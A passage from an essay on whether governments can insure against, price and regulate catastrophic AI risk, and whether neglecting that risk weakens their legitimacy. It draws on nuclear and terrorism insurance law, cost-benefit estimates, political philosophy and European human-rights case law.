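David Moss, an economic historian at Harvard Business School, argues in *When All Else Fails* (2002) that governments have been doing this kind of work for two centuries. He describes American government as "the ultimate risk manager" and divides its history into three phases. Until about 1900, lawmakers mainly protected business, with measures such as bankruptcy law. Over the next sixty years they turned to protecting workers, through injury compensation, unemployment insurance and old-age pensions. Since then they have extended protection to nearly everyone, for example through disaster relief and stricter liability for dangerous products.

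Moss thinks governments can do this because they have powers that insurers lack. They can make everyone join a scheme, so the people least at risk can't leave and push up the price for the rest. They can also tax and print money, which makes their promise to pay after a huge disaster more believable than an insurer's. He doesn't claim they always use these powers well, and he recognises that people who feel protected may take more risks.

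Limited liability, which belongs to the first phase, shows that governments help determine who bears risk in markets as well as responding when markets fail. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. American states adopted it to encourage investment, and it worked, but creditors and victims had to bear any loss the company couldn't cover. The trillion-dollar company is judgment-proof partly because legislators protected its owners. A government deciding what to do about AI companies is therefore dealing with a distribution of risk that its own laws helped create.

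Most of Moss's examples, such as injuries at work, are common enough for an insurer to count. Two American laws deal with much rarer disasters.

The first is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains, it encouraged private investment in nuclear power by capping how much a plant's owner could have to pay the public. Owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a combined total of more than $16 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the annual limit on these contributions at $24.7 million for each of 95 reactors, or about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress would have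 to approve any payment above the total, and the law doesn't specify a source for the money.

No American accident has come near the limit. Three Mile Island led to payments of about $71 million, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service report, well within the first layer of private insurance. But in 2016 Japan's economy ministry estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, more than ten times the American fund. The public bears the risk of losses beyond that fund without charging anyone for it.

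The nuclear case also shows that governments aren't always the best judges of danger. Trout reports that by the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had put it at 1 in 20,000. If this case is typical, government is needed more for its power to compel people and back insurers than for its ability to estimate risk.

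The second law is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002. Hemenway (2026) writes in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that ordinary commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped offering it. According to Trout, large building projects stopped because banks wouldn't lend without that cover. The law requires insurers to offer it and commits the government to helping them with very large losses.

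Under the terms in force since 2020, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $200 million plus a fifth of the other $500 million, or $300 million in total, and the Treasury would pay $400 million. Neither has to pay for insured losses above $100 billion in a year. The Treasury must later recover much or all of its money through surcharges on policyholders, except after the very largest attacks.

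The federal terrorism insurance programme has never had to pay a claim, according to the Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), but insurers seem to depend on it. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, terrorism cover became effectively unavailable across the country (Office of Senator Crapo, *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, 2026). The current programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 to extend it for seven years, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026), and the Senate passed its own seven-year extension in September 2026. Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reported that the two bills still differed on how large a loss must be before the government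 steps in. Politicians who agree on little else seem to accept that government is responsible for this tail risk.

Trout (2024) proposed a similar scheme for AI, in which the government would insure developers of large models directly, require them to join, and charge each one according to its risk. He added that governments too are judgment-proof when the risk is existential. A treasury that can find $100 billion after a terrorist attack probably couldn't pay for $100 trillion of harm, and it couldn't compensate anybody after human extinction. Moss's point about the power to tax and print money therefore doesn't apply to the worst disasters. The power to compel still matters, because a government can make companies take precautions and make everyone share the cost of prevention.

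### What prevention is worth

Shulman and Thornley estimate what it would be worth to Americans to prevent global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they think would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

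With a world population of less than 9 billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. If Americans are at the same risk as everyone else, the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. American agencies discount future benefits. At the highest standard rate, 7% a year for ten years, the total falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

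These assumptions are deliberately cautious. With the figures Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

This case holds even if we count only people who have already been born. About 80% of the American years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and their share of the cautious estimate is about $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley leave distant generations out for two reasons. First, many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Second, a government that did accept this would have to demand enormous sacrifices for very small reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Voters wouldn't stand for such sacrifices,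 so this view couldn't guide a democracy.

The calculation is less informative about AI than about pandemics. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They also show that the pandemic measures would be worth having just to prevent something like Covid-19, and pandemics on that scale come about once a century, whereas there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. But on the cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it had even a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

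Counting only Americans alive now limits how much this reasoning can justify spending on a tiny probability. Before discounting, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of global catastrophe is worth about $1.3 million to them, so a government shouldn't pay more than that for it. Counting 10,000 trillion possible future people at $7 million each would add $70 trillion to that value, and anyone could then demand a fortune by describing a large enough disaster. Leaving future people out removes most of this problem. An invented probability of ordinary size is harder to guard against, because someone who persuades officials that a measure will cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 can justify spending $646 billion on it.

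The economist Charles Jones considers AI separately in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) and gets much larger numbers. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

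How much of this is worth spending depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. For a rough lower estimate, Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, the share of national income that would be worth spending every year until the danger had passed. His full model gives 15.8% for the central case, and an average of over 8% when he varies the assumptions. Spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

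Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. In the central case, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. One per cent of American output is more than $250 billion a year, and it isn't clear that there is enough useful safety work to spend that on. But a country can also reduce risk by giving up output. Most of the cost of the pandemic response was lost economic activity, and slowing AI development would have the same kind of cost.

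In both calculations, the nation pays to reduce the risk. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt advanced AI, but he argues that in principle the companies should pay. He starts from the libertarian idea that people may not put others' lives at risk unless they can pay for the risk. Ordinary insurance wouldn't help, because an insurer could sell cover against the end of the world very cheaply, knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. So under what Soares calls "apocalypse insurance", the companies would pay everyone in advance for permission to put them at risk.

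If a life is valued at $10 million, as Jones values it, a company that ran a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of killing everyone would owe each American $10,000 a year. That comes to $3.3 trillion a year, more than three times what the company in the earlier example is worth, before it paid anyone abroad. Soares doesn't think the world has the means to run such a scheme, so he looks to governments instead. But the scheme would itself need something like a government to set the price and make companies pay it. That body would also have to overrule people who refused any price, unless each of them could veto the technology.

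### Putting numbers on what has never happened

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody has even imagined some of the things that could go wrong. The paper proposes a way to make progress on both problems. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and everyone repeats the exercise. Each round should identify some dangers that nobody had imagined before.

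The mathematics comes from ordinary insurance. In the simplest version, the expected annual loss is the frequency of an event multiplied by its average damage. If underwriters thought that a certain AI-assisted attack would happen once in 200 years and cost $300 billion, the attack would add $1.5 billion to the expected annual loss. A method based only on the historical record would add nothing. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to stay independent, which seems wise, since somebody who has spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely. They also want the stories to describe causes in detail, because this can suggest ways to prevent the disaster.

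*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government set up an exercise for AI modelled on a little-known part of the terrorism insurance programme. Each year, the Treasury makes insurers estimate what an imaginary attack would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia at about the same time as a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. An estimated 700 or more insurers took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the scenario exercises at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The whole insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and his co-authors expect an AI exercise to calm some fears as well as confirm others.

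It would be cheap, and government has an advantage here because it can require insurers across the industry to answer. But the Treasury asks insurers to estimate the damage from a given attack, which is easier than estimating its likelihood. And because no attack has yet led to a claim under the programme, nobody has been able to compare the estimates with actual payouts. The exercise is good evidence that insurers can put a figure on the losses from a disaster they have never seen, but it provides little evidence about whether they can judge how likely one is.

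The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can judge the odds of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they say a forecaster needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. AI forecasters have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are uncertain too. Restricting powerful AI might keep it from attackers, or it might increase the risk by leaving defenders without the tools they need.

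Narayanan and Kapoor call the chance that AI will turn catastrophically against its makers' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled whether it would. But the asteroid also illustrates why governments should take speculative risks seriously. Public money paid for much of the observing, and few people would have thought it sensible to stop looking because the risk might be zero.

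They would probably agree, since they want governments to fund research on AI risks and to monitor failures. They object mainly to restrictions, such as making companies get a licence to build powerful models. Shulman and Thornley can answer part of this objection by pointing out that a measure may be worthwhile as long as the risk is above some low level, even if nobody knows exactly how large the risk is. This answer doesn't help if nobody knows whether the measure would make things better or worse.

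Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from legitimacy that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This resembles Williams's demand that a state justify its power to each person it rules, so a government could damage its legitimacy by doing too much about AI as well as by doing too little. But leaving the companies alone isn't neutral either, because a person who thinks the danger is real can reasonably object to bearing 99% of a risk that she never accepted and that somebody else profits from.

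By November 2026 their position had become more specific. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. In the earlier essay, resilience meant improving a society's ability to withstand shocks, for example by building early warning systems and protecting critical infrastructure, much of which would help even if forecasts proved wrong.

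Resilience is a good response to uncertain odds, but it doesn't refute premise 2. A hospital can back up its own records, but it can't secure the electricity grid or profit from selling a warning system that everyone can use for free. Resilience also works only if someone is left who can recover. It could save many lives in a pandemic or after an attack on power stations, but it would be much less useful once people had permanently lost control of AI.

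### Dangers that governments make

The Australian politician Andrew Leigh applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI in *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021). He thinks private citizens tend to underestimate extreme events, and that preventing nuclear war and bioterrorism "are fundamentally problems of government". He worries about populist politics because it turns voters against the experts and institutions that might prevent a disaster.

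The economist Christopher Coyne, reviewing Leigh's book for the Independent Institute, objects that governments often cause these risks. Only governments have built nuclear weapons, and when one country arms itself, others feel less safe. Coyne also objects that Leigh counts the public goods governments provide but leaves out the harms they do, such as military pollution. He adds that the powers governments take in an emergency tend to outlast it.

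He is right about the bomb. Like the trillion-dollar company, a government with a reckless weapons programme imposes most of the risk on other people, and it is even harder to sue. The same could be true of a government that built dangerous AI for its army. The economics explains why private people struggle to provide protection by themselves and why the power to tax and compel would help, but whoever holds that power may not use it to protect anyone. Leigh's proposals for better elections don't guarantee that they will, because, as Coyne points out, voters might turn out in larger numbers and choose the populists.

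Coyne would rather rely on ordinary people working together. He cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can often manage shared resources that, in theory, they should ruin. But her best-known cases are fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where a fairly small number of people can see what their neighbours are doing. AI companies compete in secret and endanger people who are nearly all strangers to them.

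His other example is the movement against nuclear weapons, in which millions of people pressed their governments not to use them. If the movement helped prevent a nuclear war, citizens did something that officials might not have done on their own. But the campaigners were trying to change what governments did, since only governments could sign a test-ban treaty or take missiles out of service.

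## When failure to protect weakens the right to rule

A government that leaves a large danger alone has done its job badly. According to Premise 3, it also loses some of its right to do that job. This is the weakest point in the argument, because people often keep rights that they use badly. If a judge wrongly orders someone to pay damages, that person still has to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the American philosopher John Rawls thought political institutions could similarly be unjust and still legitimate, because legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. If he was right, many failures to protect people are wrongs that citizens should complain about and vote against, but they don't reduce the government's right to rule.

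Immanuel Kant thought that a ruler who broke the terms of the social contract no longer ruled legitimately, but that his subjects still had to obey him, however badly he performed. The most they could do was criticise him in print.

### An argument from climate change

The political theorist Ross Mittiga defends something very like premise 3 in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), though he is writing about the climate. He divides legitimacy into two levels. A government has *foundational legitimacy* if it can keep people safe, which includes securing food and water, repelling invaders, relieving disasters and preventing "avoidable catastrophes". A government that can't do these things isn't legitimate, "if it is even a government at all". A government has *contingent legitimacy* if it uses its power in ways that the people under it can accept. Today that usually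 means democracy and individual rights, but in other periods it meant having the right religion or ancestors.

Mittiga also considers future threats, which he thinks Hobbes and Williams failed to do. He thinks a government already lacks foundational legitimacy if its country is so exposed to these threats that the government could at any point become unable to respond, even if the country is peaceful and well fed now. This view suits tail risks very well because people can challenge a government's legitimacy before a disaster happens.

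How much this proves depends on which of two standards he means. The minimum standard, he says, is that a government must not actively undermine its own future security. The stricter one is that it must be able to respond to critical threats that nobody has identified yet. Hardly any government could meet the stricter standard. No government has been able to reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack since the superpowers first built the missiles, so by this standard there may have been no legitimate governments anywhere for more than half a century. Some people will accept that conclusion, but it doesn't depend on AI. The minimum standard is much more plausible, and it concerns what governments do more than what they are able to do.

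A reviewer of Mittiga's later book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, doubts in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the two levels can be kept apart. Every society lives with some crime and disorder, and how much is acceptable is a political question for citizens, so it belongs on the second level. The same goes for how much climate risk is too much. The objection is even stronger for tail risks. A famine is clearly intolerable, but whether a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe is intolerable depends on what people would have to give up to reduce it. If a government accepts that risk after an honest public debate, it may have judged badly, but it hasn't obviously failed to provide security. Citizens have a stronger complaint if the government prevented that debate.

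The separation matters because Mittiga thinks that foundational legitimacy takes priority when the two conflict. In a real emergency, he argues, a government may suspend some democratic procedures or individual rights, and may even have to. He suggests that any suspension should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of working, and go no further than the crisis requires. He presents the argument as a warning to act before things get that bad. He gives foundational legitimacy priority because people can't live well unless they are alive. That reason is hard to dispute when death is imminent, but it is less persuasive when the risk is 1 in 1,000 per year. In 999 years out of 1,000, the catastrophe wouldn't have happened anyway, and people would have to live through those years without the rights they gave up.

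### Four meanings of "cannot manage"

A government that "cannot manage" a danger might be unable to rule out a disaster, or unable even to make one less likely. It might be able to make one less likely but not try, or it might try but do worse than an available alternative. People easily confuse these meanings, and not all of them count against a government.

No government could rule out every disaster, and neither could anyone who replaced it, so a government can't lose its legitimacy merely for failing to do so. Being unable to reduce the risk at all is much rarer. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will hit the Earth in six months and kill nearly everyone. Nobody has a rocket that could deflect it, and nobody could have built one in time. It is hard to see what the government has done to lose its right to rule. Mittiga's word "avoidable" seems to excuse it. Hobbes would let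 people save themselves if they could, but he couldn't tell them to obey somebody else, since nobody else can protect them. The government can also still ration food, keep the hospitals open and tell people the truth. If the ministers instead sent the army to seize other people's bunkers for themselves, they would lose their claim to obedience because of the seizures, not because they failed to stop the asteroid.

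Now suppose that twenty years earlier astronomers had told the same government that early warning would make it possible to deflect an asteroid, and it closed its only observatory to save money. It can't do anything now, but that is no excuse, because it knew it could have acted earlier. A government would be in the same position if it let all its technical staff leave and then said it lacked the expertise to inspect AI models. Whether a government's inability to manage a danger excuses it can depend on when that inability began.

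Most countries have no frontier AI developer on their territory and no way to inspect one abroad. Paraguay, for example, can do almost nothing to reduce the chance that an American company's model will one day kill people in Asunción. If inability alone cost a government its legitimacy, Paraguay's government would have a weaker claim to rule than the US government simply because of where some companies had put their offices. Paraguay can still protect its hospitals and power stations and ask for a treaty. Its citizens can fairly complain if it doesn't, but their complaint would be about its failure to try, not its inability to control the risk.

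Premise 3 is best supported by the case of a government that could reduce a danger but doesn't try. FEE, an American libertarian outlet, quotes Mittiga as saying that governments "able but unwilling" to confront the climate crisis are for that reason less legitimate. FEE was attacking him for favouring authoritarian rule, but this remark doesn't depend on his views about emergencies.

One explanation of why negligence should affect a government's rights as well as its reputation is that the government stops others from doing what it neglects. *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (Buchanan, 2002) describes political power as the attempt to hold a monopoly on making, applying and enforcing law in a territory. A state suppresses anyone who tries to enforce rules of their own, so citizens worried about a dangerous laboratory must leave it to officials to shut it down. If the officials never act,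 the state is like a lifeguard who stays in her chair and keeps other rescuers out of the water, which does more harm than swimming badly but letting others help.

A government can be negligent without a disaster following, though. Suppose two countries each have a dozen laboratories that work on lethal viruses. The first never inspects them, although its scientists keep warning that a leak could kill a million people, and for twenty years nothing leaks. The second inspects every laboratory each month and closes the two worst, but a freak accident at one of the others kills a million people. If the second government took every reasonable precaution, its citizens were terribly unlucky but still got the protection they were entitled to, even though its record is far worse. The first government wronged its citizens every year without their finding out. If results decided legitimacy, its right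 to rule would have depended for twenty years on the luck of avoiding a leak.

Results can also matter because a million deaths might leave the careful government unable to run its courts or feed its cities. On Mittiga's account, it would then lose its legitimacy because it could no longer do these things, even though it was not at fault.

A government that runs good courts and schools but ignores one lethal hazard is harder to judge, and the judgment depends partly on the size of the hazard. Suppose murder kills one person in 100,000 each year, and the ignored hazard has a 1% yearly chance of killing a tenth of the population. The hazard's expected toll is 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people, a hundred times the toll from murder, so even excellent policing addresses only about 1% of the expected deaths. If the hazard's yearly chance is only 1 in 10,000, the two tolls are equal. Ignoring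 it would still be a serious failure, but most of the country's protections would be working, and calling the government illegitimate would seem an exaggeration. So the argument that a government loses legitimacy by neglecting AI risk depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is, which nobody can say with much confidence.

The last meaning, doing worse than an available alternative, applies to nearly every government almost always. Japanese managers might run British trains better than British managers do, but that wouldn't give Japan the right to rule any part of Britain. It also matters what the alternative is. If it is a better policy at a similar cost, and the government knows about it and has no reason to refuse it, refusing comes close to not trying. If it is the opposition party, voters can elect it. Premise 3 supports moving authority away from the state only if the alternative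 is a different ruler altogether, and changing rulers may not fix the problem. *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, a 2025 essay in the Journal of Democracy, points out that fossil-fuel interests can capture climate policy in autocracies as well as democracies.

### What a quiet record is worth

The example of the two countries also raises a practical difficulty, because citizens mostly judge governments by what happens. As with hazard B, a long period without a disaster is weak evidence about a rare danger.

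Suppose a careful government holds the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and a negligent one lets it rise to 1%. The careful government has a 98% chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe (0.999^20), and the negligent one has an 82% chance (0.99^20). Twenty years without a catastrophe are therefore only 1.2 times as likely under the careful government. Someone who initially thought a government was equally likely to be careful or negligent should, after those 20 years, be about 55% confident that it is careful. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a catastrophe.

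Of 100 careful and 100 negligent governments, about 180 would have a clean record after 20 years, and 82 of those would be negligent. About 20 would have had a catastrophe, including two of the careful ones. A catastrophe is therefore much better evidence of whether a government is negligent than a clean record is, favouring negligence by about 9 to 1, but it comes only after people have died.

Counting near misses would make it much easier to tell a careful government from a negligent one. Suppose near misses are twenty times as common as catastrophes, so that the careful government has one in 2% of years and the negligent government in 20% of years. The chance of 20 years without a near miss is then 67% for the careful government and just over 1% for the negligent one, so a clean record is nearly 60 times as likely under the careful government. But this works only if someone records the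 near misses. A government that never inspects laboratories won't hear about a broken seal or a sick technician, so its official record may well be cleaner than a careful government's.

That leaves conduct, which citizens can judge by asking whether officials looked for the danger and what they did about what they found. This is less satisfying than counting deaths, and a government can partly fake good conduct by publishing plans that nobody carries out. Judging conduct also takes knowledge that most voters don't have. So even if premise 3 is true, people will often be unable to tell whether their own government has lost any of its right to rule.

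### Raz and authority that varies

Most of the theories so far treat the right to rule as one thing that a government has or lacks, but Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority divides it into parts. Raz thought that an authority's job is to serve the people it directs by helping them do what they already have reason to do. His dependence thesis says that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to those people. For example, a laboratory director has a reason not to infect her neighbours even without a law requiring it, and a safety regulation should be based on reasons like hers.

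Under his *normal justification thesis*, a person or institution has authority over someone if she is "likely to better comply with the reasons which apply" to her by treating its directives as binding than by trying to decide for herself what to do. Its directives then replace her own judgement about those reasons. A patient who has good grounds to trust her pharmacist about a dose follows the pharmacist's number rather than averaging it with her own guess.

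The test compares one person's judgement with one authority's on a given subject, so the result can vary by subject and by person. A government may know a lot about bridges and very little about AI, so people should follow its building code but may have no such reason to follow its advice on AI models. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gave the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety even though her neighbours are.

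On this view, a government can have authority over a frontier developer even though the developer's engineers probably know more about its models than any official does, because the company may not act on what they know. Suppose a company's engineers recognise 90% of the models that are too dangerous to release, and government inspectors recognise only 80%, but commercial pressure leads the company to release a quarter of the dangerous models its engineers catch. The company would hold back 67.5% of the dangerous models on its own, and 80% if it followed the inspectors' instructions. (This ignores safe models that either side might hold back by mistake.) The inspectors therefore have authority over the company, although they know less than its engineers. If they recognised only half the dangerous models, they would have no authority over this company, but they might still have it over a more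 reckless one.

Under Raz's test, a government's past failures also matter only as evidence about whether its new rules are good. If a government ignores AI for ten years and then issues a good rule, people who would do better by following it should start following it straight away.

Raz comes closer than any other philosopher here to supporting a transfer of authority to whoever manages AI best. His critics see this as a flaw in his theory, the service conception of authority. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test of whether laws help people act on their reasons fails to capture when a democracy has legitimate authority. The test leaves out the part that people in a democracy have in making the laws that bind them. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that the theory can't explain why democratic decisions should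 be sounder than others, or why they might bind people apart from their usefulness. So even if a company wrote better AI rules than a parliament, citizens might still lose something by living under them.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz acknowledged that many people found his account implausibly thin. He modified it by adding that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and that even a better judge has no authority over those matters. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example. Testing a model that might help someone build a weapon surely isn't such a matter, but deciding how much risk a country should take for the sake of new medicines and faster growth might be. If so, an expert's better judgement about the size of the risk doesn't entitle her to decide whether to take it.

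### How much justice a government needs

Buchanan is more demanding than Raz about what makes a ruler legitimate. He thinks political power exists above all to achieve justice, and that a government must meet a minimum standard of justice before it may rule. It must do "a credible job" of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under its power, by means that respect those same rights. It must also not have wrongly displaced a legitimate government. Where a country has the institutions to choose its rulers democratically, those rulers must have been chosen that way.

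He derives the minimum from a duty he thinks everyone has to help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their basic rights, as long as the burden isn't excessive. Nobody has a right to be exempt from a duty of justice like this one, so a government that makes people contribute doesn't wrong them. But a government that protects nobody can't use this defence.

So a government must meet a threshold to be legitimate at all, but governments above it can be more or less legitimate. Buchanan calls a government minimally legitimate if it meets the basic conditions in a place where democratic choice isn't yet possible, and fully legitimate if it also has democratic authorisation. The philosopher Jean Hampton similarly distinguished the minimal legitimacy of a state that can enforce solutions to its people's problems from the full moral legitimacy of one that is also just.

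A government can do a credible job despite mistakes and bad luck, so the careful government with the laboratory accident would pass. It can't make up for abandoning one group of people by protecting another, because it has to protect everyone's basic rights. But Buchanan doesn't settle whether it can make up for ignoring one danger by handling the others well. An AI catastrophe could kill people from every group, and a government that ignores this danger might be doing a good job against every other threat to their lives. The comparison with the murder rate probably gives the right answer, which is that the larger the ignored danger is relative to the dangers the government does protect people from, the harder it is to call the whole job credible.

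Buchanan distinguishes the state, a lasting structure of institutions, from the government, the people who currently hold the main positions in it. If ministers neglect AI, citizens can replace them and keep the state. The state's legitimacy is in doubt only if no ministers could do a credible job within its institutions. Critics of governments' record on AI don't always say whether they mean the government or the state. Sirota complains about politicians, whom he thinks the industry has bought, and voters could replace them. Amodei compared the institutions themselves to a slow-moving tree-creature, and electing new people would do little to speed them up.

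### Losing authority and gaining it

If a government neglects AI so badly that it loses its authority over the subject, it doesn't follow that anyone else gains that authority. Even someone who could manage AI better wouldn't gain it for that reason alone, just as a passenger who drives better than the driver doesn't acquire a licence when she loses hers.

Like Estlund, Buchanan separates knowing best from having a right to rule. He calls an expert such as a car mechanic or an astronomer *authoritative* when her telling us to do something is a good reason to do it. A company that understands AI better than any government may be authoritative in this sense, but it would need a further justification for making people obey it.

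The philosopher Christopher Wellman has argued that states may coerce people to protect others from peril, because everyone has a duty to help those in peril when the burden isn't too great. That reasoning could also justify coercion by anyone else able to prevent a catastrophe. Buchanan objects that if "peril" means physical danger, the argument supports only a minimal state that keeps people physically safe. A company that used it to take charge of AI couldn't also use it to justify writing tax law. Buchanan also objects that Wellman doesn't exclude usurpers, so the argument would justify the rule of someone who overthrew a legitimate government and then protected people well.

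Ability also doesn't establish who in particular should rule, because several companies and a few foreign governments might all be capable of managing AI, and each would have the same claim to be in charge. Buchanan therefore rejects the idea that people must support whoever effectively wields power, at least where they are able to choose. An election gives a reason why one ruler should govern rather than another who is equally capable. It also gives citizens a reason to comply that is based on respect for each other as equals, not on the ruler's skill.

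Nobody can yet show much skill at managing this risk. A company that has built frontier models for ten years without a catastrophe has even weaker evidence of skill than the government that has gone 20 years without one. By the same arithmetic, the company's record is 1.1 times as likely if it is careful as if it is negligent.

Buchanan does describe one situation in which a capable protector can gain authority without a vote. When a state has collapsed, or has never been democratic, people may have no institutions for choosing who governs. Following Jeremy Waldron, he allows that one candidate may stand out, perhaps only because it already has the most support, and that people who care about justice will then rally behind it. They should also start building the institutions that would let them choose. A democracy that regulates AI badly is not in this situation, because it can still hold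 an election.

A government that neglects the risks of AI most plausibly loses its monopoly on regulating AI, while keeping the right to regulate it. If it lost that right too, companies could ignore the first sensible AI law it passed after years of inaction, and the people it had neglected would suffer. But a national government that does nothing about a deadly hazard is in a poor position to forbid its provinces to inspect laboratories, or to punish an engineer who warns the public. It can regain its monopoly by protecting people from the hazard.

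### A premise that is easier to defend

The most defensible version of premise 3 is therefore a good deal narrower than the original:

*A government weakens its claim to exclusive control over how people deal with a grave danger if it could make the danger much smaller, at a cost its people could reasonably bear, and persistently makes no credible attempt to do so.*

A government loses its legitimacy altogether only if its neglect is so broad, or the neglected danger so large, that it no longer credibly protects people's basic rights. Libertarians and consent theorists will still object that the government may never have had a right to rule, but most of the other philosophers discussed here could accept something like this view. A government's failure to protect people doesn't give anyone else a right to rule.

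The narrower premise 3 applies only to governments that could reduce the danger and are not trying to, which is hard to combine with premise 4, that present governments cannot manage AI catastrophe. A critic who argues that no government could keep up with AI is giving governments an excuse. The critic can still say that governments made themselves incapable, by letting their experts go or by promising companies not to interfere, but then has to show when governments did this and what they knew at the time.

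## The legal duty to protect life from large hazards

When a hazard kills people and their relatives sue the government, European judges ask what officials knew about the danger and whether they made a reasonable attempt to reduce it. This test is close to the narrower version of premise 3, but a government that fails it doesn't lose any of its authority.

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. It restricts killing by officials, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled that it also imposes *positive obligations*, which are duties to act to protect people.

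### What officials knew

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. The city had used the tip since the early 1970s, and people had gradually built a slum beside it without permission. In May 1991 three experts reported to a local court that the tip had no system for collecting methane and could explode. Officials at several levels knew of the report within weeks. Three councils asked the court to set the report aside, and the city council later opposed an attempt to close the tip. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and refuse buried about ten homes. The district council told the press, "We knew it and were expecting it." Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case against Turkey.

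The Court found that Turkey had violated Article 2. A state violates the article if its officials "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to people's lives and failed to act. By "immediate", the Court seems to have meant that the danger already existed and nobody was reducing it. It can't have meant that the harm would happen within days, because almost two years passed between the warning and the explosion. The words "ought to have known" also make it harder for a government that didn't look for a risk, like the one that closed its observatory, to use its ignorance as an excuse.

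The Court also described the rules a state must have for dangerous activities. The rules must suit the activity and its level of risk, and cover licensing, operation, security and supervision. They must require the people in charge to take practical precautions, and include a way to find faults and mistakes. The public has a right to information about the danger. These requirements apply to private activities as well as public ones, which matters for AI because companies build most of it.

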